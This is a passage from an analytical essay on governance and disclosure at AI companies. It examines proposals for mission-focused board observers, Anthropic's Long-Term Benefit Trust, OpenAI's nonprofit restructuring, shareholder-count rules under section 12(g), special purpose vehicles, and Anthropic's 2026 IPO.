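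These limits exist partly to protect the observer from legal duties. British law treats a person as a "shadow director", with a director's duties, if the board is accustomed to acting on that person's instructions. Delaware's courts impose duties on outsiders who actually control a board. Packin and Alon-Beck concede that courts might also impose them on an observer who became too influential.

A 2025 Delaware case suggests that courts will accept a board observer who serves someone other than investors, although the observer in that case would have reported to a government committee. Nano Dimension, an Israeli company, had agreed to buy Desktop Metal, a US maker of industrial 3D printers with customers in missile defence, then tried to back out. It objected, among other things, that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) wanted a US citizen as a board observer,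 whose loyalty would be to the American government. The Court of Chancery found that an observer who only monitored compliance would take no control away from the company, and ordered Nano to complete the purchase.

The authors call their wider programme the Impact Governance Stack. It has four parts:

- laws on PBCs and similar companies that recognise mission observers and shield them from liability;
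- investor stewardship codes, the voluntary standards for how large shareholders oversee companies, that include observers;
- published results, measured against sustainability reporting standards, with an account of the observer's role;
- professional training and accreditation for observers.

The reporting part of the proposal suits a company that promises to cut carbon emissions better than an AI lab, since there is no agreed measure of whether AI benefits humanity. *The Impact Observer* covers AI labs only briefly, and its main example is a climate technology company. OpenAI appears only in the footnotes, which quote its charter, cite *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* on its move towards profit, and refer to the antitrust statement in Musk's case. In it, Packin and Alon-Beck do not discuss Altman's dismissal or Microsoft's seat at OpenAI, and they leave a full treatment of benefit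 corporations to a later paper.

### What the authors' surveys can support

Packin and Alon-Beck ran two small surveys in 2025. Eleven lawyers and investment professionals answered one at a New York University conference on social enterprise in June. Six thought the main advantage of an observer for sustainability and impact was expertise without extra liability, and four chose stakeholder trust. Eight were mainly concerned that the observer would be symbolic, or "green window-dressing". In the article's introduction, Packin and Alon-Beck write that only "a few" feared this. They also write that most respondents expected an impact observer to detect problems sooner than directors would, but the printed questionnaire has no question about that.

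The other survey collected 22 questionnaires from private equity and venture capital lawyers at an American Bar Association meeting in April. About a third had encountered shadow-director questions at least occasionally, and only about two thought company managers understood the risk reasonably well. The article reports that nearly two-thirds supported legal protection for genuine observers, but the question they answered was about clearer definitions or wider protection concerning shadow directors and did not mention observers.

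The authors describe the samples as small, self-selected and exploratory, and say that the New York answers reflect expectations, not recorded performance. They are less careful with the 2023 venture capital survey. They cite it as evidence that companies with observers have fewer losses from cyber incidents, although they state in an earlier footnote that the survey collected no performance data of this kind.

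Economists have found conflicting effects of board observers on share prices. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2026), Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala report that a company's shares fall when an activist investor wins the right to appoint an observer. Activists might settle for observers at companies they already expect to do badly. To account for this, the researchers used the risk of shareholder lawsuits in the activist's home region, which affects the choice between a directorship and an observer's seat but should be unrelated to the target company, and they still found a fall. Profitability also tended to decline in later years, though the researchers do not claim that observers caused this. Blomkvist and Redor (2026), in *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?*, studied observers in general and found that share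 prices rose, especially when the observer brought resources or monitoring.

The two findings are compatible if investors welcome an extra adviser but are disappointed when an activist settles for a seat without a vote. Neither study shows whether observers protect a mission. An observer who persuaded a company to give up profitable but harmful business might well lower its share price.

### An impact observer in November 2023

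The proposal looks weak given what happened at OpenAI. Four directors had the votes and the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out for a week. An observer could not have dismissed him, and would have had no more leverage over the employees or Microsoft than the directors had.

Packin and Alon-Beck's case for the role depends on the observer acting before a disagreement becomes a crisis. They cite psychological research in which a persistent dissenter led group members to think more widely and share information they had kept to themselves. That would help a board whose members agree too easily, but OpenAI's directors disagreed openly, and their complaint was that Altman did not tell them enough. An observer who read the same board papers would have been just as surprised by ChatGPT's release. Sutskever got his evidence from Murati, so to get the same evidence an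 observer would have needed a right to question staff in private, which the proposal does not include.

With that right, an observer might have given the directors a written, independent warning months before the vote, which would have been better evidence than one executive's screenshots. The directors could also have shown it to the employees, who received almost no explanation. Some might have accepted a slower, better documented process, but others were loyal to Altman or wanted the share sale to go ahead, and a report would not have changed that.

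The risk of window-dressing depends largely on who appoints the observer. A chief executive would be unlikely to choose a persistent critic. Four of the eleven New York respondents wanted public-interest groups to nominate observers, and only two wanted the board or management to do it. Rosemary Addis, a company director and strategist who wrote the journal's commentary on the article, also asks for more clarity about who would appoint observers. She warns that companies could treat the appointment as a formality, and that a campaign to write observers into law could delay reform of directors' own duties.

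### The danger of guardians with too much power

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, argue that what they call self-appointed mission guardians may do too much and end up harming both the investors and the mission. These guardians choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect them to give in to commercial pressure instead.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for two decades. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors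 wanted. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman stayed, and Murati and Sutskever, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded, eventually left to start competing companies. The comparison is only partly convincing. OpenAI's investors were in real danger for several days, but the planned share sale still went ahead within three months. Sutskever and Murati might also have left a company run by Altman even without the failed dismissal. And the directors, though able to start the crisis, could not control how it ended because others had more power than they did. *Amoral Drift* also attributes their defeat to this difference in power.

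An impact observer would avoid most of this danger, because someone without a vote cannot dismiss a chief executive or cancel a contract. Anthropic chose an arrangement in between when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that pays no dividends but lets it elect a majority of the board, four of seven directors in early 2026. Some decisions, listed in an agreement that is not public, need the consent of either 61 percent of the directors or a particular investor-appointed director. The trust's four appointees make up only 57 percent of the board, so they cannot make those decisions alone.

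A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped design the trust call this "a kind of failsafe" in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and say that the required majority rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They think investors would use it mainly against trustees who behaved unreasonably, and that the threat alone would discourage overreach. By contrast, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the same clause may let investors remove the trust's power whenever it matters.

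Which of them is right depends heavily on the size of the majority needed for an override, which Anthropic had not disclosed when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. Its seven founders then held slightly under 2 percent of the shares each, or nearly 14 percent together. Voting together, they could block an override that needed 90 percent of the shares, but not one that needed 75 percent. Fried and Reiter expect later share issues to shrink the founders' percentage, making an override harder for them to block.

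An impact observer could also be more useful reporting to the trust than in the role Packin and Alon-Beck describe. In early 2026 none of the directors the trustees had chosen was a trustee, so the trustees had to rely on other people to learn what happened in the boardroom. An observer would give them an independent account, and they could replace a director who ignored the observer's warnings.

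## Valuation, ownership and disclosure at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

A board observer sees documents that most of a private company's shareholders never see. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year, publish shorter reports every quarter, and describe their main risks. Private companies usually don't have to publish this information, however large they grow. Alon-Beck and Livingstone (2022) argue in *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* that Congress meant widely owned companies to report whether or not they were listed, and that unicorns avoid the requirement by keeping their official number of shareholders low.

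### How section 12(g) counts shareholders

The rule is section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1964. At the time, many companies' shares traded through dealers outside the stock exchanges, and buyers lacked the protections that shareholders of listed companies had. Congress used the number of shareholders to decide which of these companies should report. The SEC conceded that this number was only a "rough, indirect measure" of trading, but no better measure was available.

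A company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares once it has 2,000 holders of record (owners listed on the company's books), or 500 who are not accredited investors, a category based mainly on income and wealth. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit from 500 holders of any kind and excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count. A registered company must publish regular reports, but it does not have to sell shares to the public.

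Suppose a company has 1,700 holders of record, all accredited, and 400 more investors want to buy in. They invest through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a shell entity that holds shares, or a claim on shares, in one company. The company's books list the SPV as one holder, so the count rises to 1,701. If the 400 had bought directly, the count would have risen to 2,100 and the company would have had to register. Similarly, 500 customers who buy through one broker usually appear on the books as a single holder.

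SEC Rule 12g5-1(b)(3) requires a company to count the underlying owners if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form of ownership serves primarily to circumvent section 12(g). But an SPV nearly always has another purpose too. Mercury, a startup, raised about $5 million from some 2,500 people and recorded them as a single entry on its shareholder list, which it said publicly kept it from triggering section 12(g). The arrangement also gave Mercury one person to deal with instead of 2,500, which would make it hard to prove that evasion was the primary purpose. The SEC said in 2012 that the rule "may be applicable only in limited circumstances".

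Alon-Beck and Livingstone also collected the number of holders of record that 59 companies reported when they went public. Five had more than 2,000, including Uber with 2,223 and UiPath with 3,702. They describe such companies as having broken the limit, but the figures don't show this, because a company's offering document normally counts every registered holder, including employees whom section 12(g) has ignored since 2012. The research is better evidence of how little outsiders can find out about ownership. Alon-Beck and Livingstone identified UiPath Angels, LLC as a part-owner of UiPath only after reading numerous filings by hand and drawing conclusions from related names.

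They want Congress to count employees again and to add a test based on how many shares are available for public trading, an idea they take from the law professor John Coffee. They expected little from a divided Congress, so they also propose changes the SEC could make alone. It could delete "primarily" from the anti-evasion rule and redefine a holder of record as whoever makes the investment decision and benefits from it.

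Deleting "primarily" seems the more useful of the two for SPVs. Alon-Beck and Livingstone suggest identifying the real holders by who votes the shares. This would work for a broker's customers, who receive the voting papers, but an SPV's manager often votes for everyone in it, so the 400 investors might still count as one holder. Alon-Beck and Livingstone also hope that a federal registry of company owners, created to combat money laundering, would make it easy to identify the investors behind an SPV. By their description, however, the registry covers only people who control an entity or own at least 25 percent of it, and each of 400 equal investors would own only 0.25 percent.

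### What OpenAI owed its nonprofit

The lack of public information also mattered when OpenAI tried to end nonprofit control. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion and reportedly promised investors that it would change its structure within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. In December the board proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), Fortune (2024) reported. The nonprofit would keep a large block of shares, and independent financial advisers would determine how many.

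The nonprofit stood to lose control of the company and its right to any profits above the investors' caps. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) explains that the law required fair compensation for what the nonprofit gave up, so the board had to put a price on OpenAI's technology. Bret Taylor, the chairman, was in an awkward position because he wanted more resources for the nonprofit while preparing the business to leave the nonprofit's control.

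That November, Alon-Beck told Yahoo Finance that OpenAI's limited transparency made the company hard to value, according to Case Western Reserve University's summary, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI and transparency* (2024). She also said that traditional methods were less reliable for a company with such unusual assets and structure, and recommended treating any valuation as a range.

Estimates of the value of the nonprofit's claim could vary widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the caps let investors take $200 billion in total, and anything beyond that belongs to the nonprofit. Suppose also that OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of generating $150 billion, all of which goes to investors, and a 10 percent chance of generating $1.2 trillion, which leaves the nonprofit $1 trillion. On average, the nonprofit's claim is worth $100 billion. An adviser who put the chance of the larger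 outcome at 5 percent would value the claim at $50 billion, and one who put it at 2 percent would value it at $20 billion.

Better accounts would help much more in estimating the first outcome than the second, which depends on a forecast about technology. Alon-Beck's advice to use a range would therefore hold even if OpenAI were fully transparent. But the nonprofit had to receive a definite number of shares, so someone had to choose a point in the range.

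After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities' assets, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It reached a final agreement with them in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation. It received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27 percent.

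A year earlier, according to Transformer, OpenAI had reportedly planned to give the nonprofit a stake worth about $37.5 billion, roughly 24 percent of the company's then-recent $157 billion valuation. So the nonprofit's percentage barely changed, and most of the apparent gain came from OpenAI's higher valuation. The nonprofit mainly gained control between the two plans.

The $130 billion figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that the whole company was worth $500 billion, a valuation based on the price at which employees sold shares to a few large investors. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported the plan for this sale, which involved little more than 1 percent of the company. The sale freed employees from the golden handcuffs that Alon-Beck had described in 2019, but it was weak evidence of what the rest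 of the company would sell for.

Musk's lawsuit could have reopened OpenAI's conversion, but the court dismissed it in May 2026 (Ambient Advantage, *Karpathy Joins Anthropic, Musk v. OpenAI Dismissed, and Google's Agentic OS Arrives*, 2026). Because the case failed on timing, the trial never decided whether the nonprofit had received enough. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. A commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026) said it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked them to modify it if the company's structure got in the way of an IPO at a reasonable valuation.

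### The warnings about unauthorized shares

By then many people who could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly were buying interests in special purpose vehicles (SPVs) instead. In May 2026 both companies' warnings about such deals alarmed investors. Alon-Beck responded on 15 May with *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*, an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She writes that Silicon Valley had spent years "using opacity as a growth strategy". She argues that SPVs had brought the companies billions of dollars while keeping their official shareholder counts low, and that venture funds, lawyers, regulators and the companies all knew this and did not object. In her account, the companies began calling the same arrangements invalid once they were preparing to go public and wanted a tidy list of owners.

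Alon-Beck made the same point to Bloomberg. She called Anthropic's action a "reckoning" for private markets and asked whether trillion-dollar private companies should have to meet public companies' disclosure rules, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Anthropic sends jolt through market for buying shares in hot pre-IPO startups* (2026).

The essay presents the warnings as announcements made on 11 May, but the companies had published versions of them earlier.

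| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | OpenAI publishes its warning |
| 11 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its warning |
| Late April 2026 | Anthropic gives investors 48 hours to bid for new shares |
| 11 May 2026 | Anthropic's warning, now naming eight firms, draws wide attention |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic announces that it has raised $65 billion |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO |
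| June 2026 | OpenAI does the same about a week later |

In its notice, OpenAI (2025) declared void any transfer without its written consent and listed SPVs among the deals it did not endorse. IANS's *OpenAI warns against unauthorised equity transactions via various means, including SPVs* quoted the text in August 2025. ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI's latest warnings sent shockwaves* (2026) treats much the same wording as new in May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) more accurately describes Anthropic as having expanded a ban. The restrictions predate OpenAI's notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* reports that both companies had long included them in their shareholder agreements and that eager buyers had overlooked them.

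The earlier dates weaken Alon-Beck's claim about motive, more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI issued its warning eleven months before it filed for an IPO, while Anthropic issued its first warning less than four months before filing and the expanded one three weeks before. Anthropic was also still raising money in May, so it hadn't waited until it no longer needed private investors. But Fortune (2026) describes investor demand so strong that Anthropic could ask for bids and choose among them. A company in that position can do without SPVs, which fits her view that it turned against them when they stopped being useful.

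Her claim that SPVs financed the companies combines two kinds of deal. A company gets the money when an SPV buys new shares, but if the SPV buys existing shares from an employee or early investor, the seller gets it. The company then benefits only indirectly, for instance because staff can raise cash without an IPO. Fortune (2026) reports that SPVs handle a substantial portion of these resales. Neither company discloses in its notice how much it had raised by selling new shares to SPVs, so outsiders can't check the larger part of her accusation.

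Alon-Beck also writes that Anthropic went further than OpenAI by calling unapproved transfers void, though OpenAI used the same word. A clearer difference is that Anthropic (2026) bars SPVs from acquiring its stock, whereas OpenAI allows transfers it has approved and concedes that not every offer is a problem. Anthropic also published a list that first named eight firms, including the well-known trading platforms Hiive and Forge. Both replied that they handled only transfers the company had approved, and Hiive's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given no advance notice. Anthropic cut the list to four firms in late May and later to one, Unicorns Exchange, but said that removal did not amount to approval.

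It is uncertain how many of these deals are void. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) points out that under Delaware law, a restriction that a company imposes after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if they agree to it. Some SPVs never acquire shares but sign a contract with an approved shareholder who promises to pass on the proceeds. A company can hardly police such contracts. If the shareholder defaults, the SPV's investors have a claim against the shareholder but not against Anthropic. Axios expected little enforcement because lawsuits over ownership could have delayed the IPO.

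Buyers began losing money before any court had considered their rights. ThePrint reports that on one trading platform, tokens tied to Anthropic's value fell by about 21 percent and those tied to OpenAI's by about 27 percent. Many buyers had bought a stake in an SPV that owned a stake in another SPV, and could not tell whether anyone in the chain held approved shares. This supports the least disputable claim in Alon-Beck's essay, that people invested without knowing whether they had enforceable rights.

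Her argument about section 12(g) is harder to apply to the two companies. She does not say how many holders of record either company had, or how many investors those holders represented, so it is unclear whether SPVs kept either company below the limit. The companies' knowledge would matter under the anti-evasion rule, and OpenAI's notice shows that it knew of SPVs by July 2025. But most buyers used SPVs because they had no other way to invest, so a regulator would have trouble showing that the main purpose was to keep down the number of holders of record. Alon-Beck and Livingstone wanted the SEC to remove that difficulty.

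### Whether disclosure would help

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, thinks scholars have exaggerated the danger of unicorns. Platt (2021), in *Unicorniphobia*, argues that pushing them towards public status may not make them behave better and could make them behave worse. He also says critics rely heavily on Uber and Theranos without showing that the reforms they propose would have prevented the harm at either company. He argues that some unicorns benefit society in ways that depend on the present rules. His example is Moderna, which he thinks might not have developed its Covid-19 vaccine so quickly if stricter rules had disrupted its early years.

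The point about Theranos also applies to Alon-Beck, who opened an article with that company. Her best example is Good Technology, where employees bought shares without knowing the company was in distress. Platt's objections do little to rebut that example because they concern harm to society more than what shareholders know.

Moderna is a fair challenge to some reforms but not necessarily to others. In Alon-Beck and Livingstone's data, it had 484 holders of record when it listed in December 2018. Restoring the old limit of 500 would therefore not have made it report sooner, but counting the people behind brokers and SPVs might have.

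Anthropic's June filing was confidential, so the SEC could review the documents before the public saw them. Garfinkle (2026) expected outsiders to learn much more if the company went ahead with the offering. Outsiders had so far relied on figures such as annualized revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year and can mislead when growth is uneven.

The filing of 2 November 2026, which Fortune reported on that month, showed that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An employee deciding whether to exercise options in May would have wanted to know about such commitments.

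Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. As a listed company, it must now report regardless of how many shareholders it has, so the shareholder count under section 12(g) no longer matters. The listing also makes it easier for employees and early backers to sell their shares, as Fiegerman (2026) had noted in June.

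Investors still disagreed about what Anthropic was worth when audited accounts were available to everyone. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, fell below it within a week and, according to Fortune, were about 45 percent above it on 4 December. The price swung by more than $37 a share in about two weeks. Alon-Beck's advice about OpenAI in 2024, to think in ranges, seems just as sound for a public AI company.

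A public offering also doesn't settle who has the legal authority, and the accountability, to resolve conflicts between Anthropic's mission and its shareholders' profits, a question Alon-Beck raised with the magazine *Inc.* in July (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic's new ad*, 2026). New shareholders can read Anthropic's accounts, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to limit their say over the board. A few weeks before her comments to *Inc.*, Alon-Beck discussed accountability in AI in a radio interview about the OpenAI trial (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI trial*, 2026).

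OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. Fortune reported its confidential filing in June, and that Altman had said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in the company, and the public it is supposed to benefit still has no published accounts from which to judge the stake's value.
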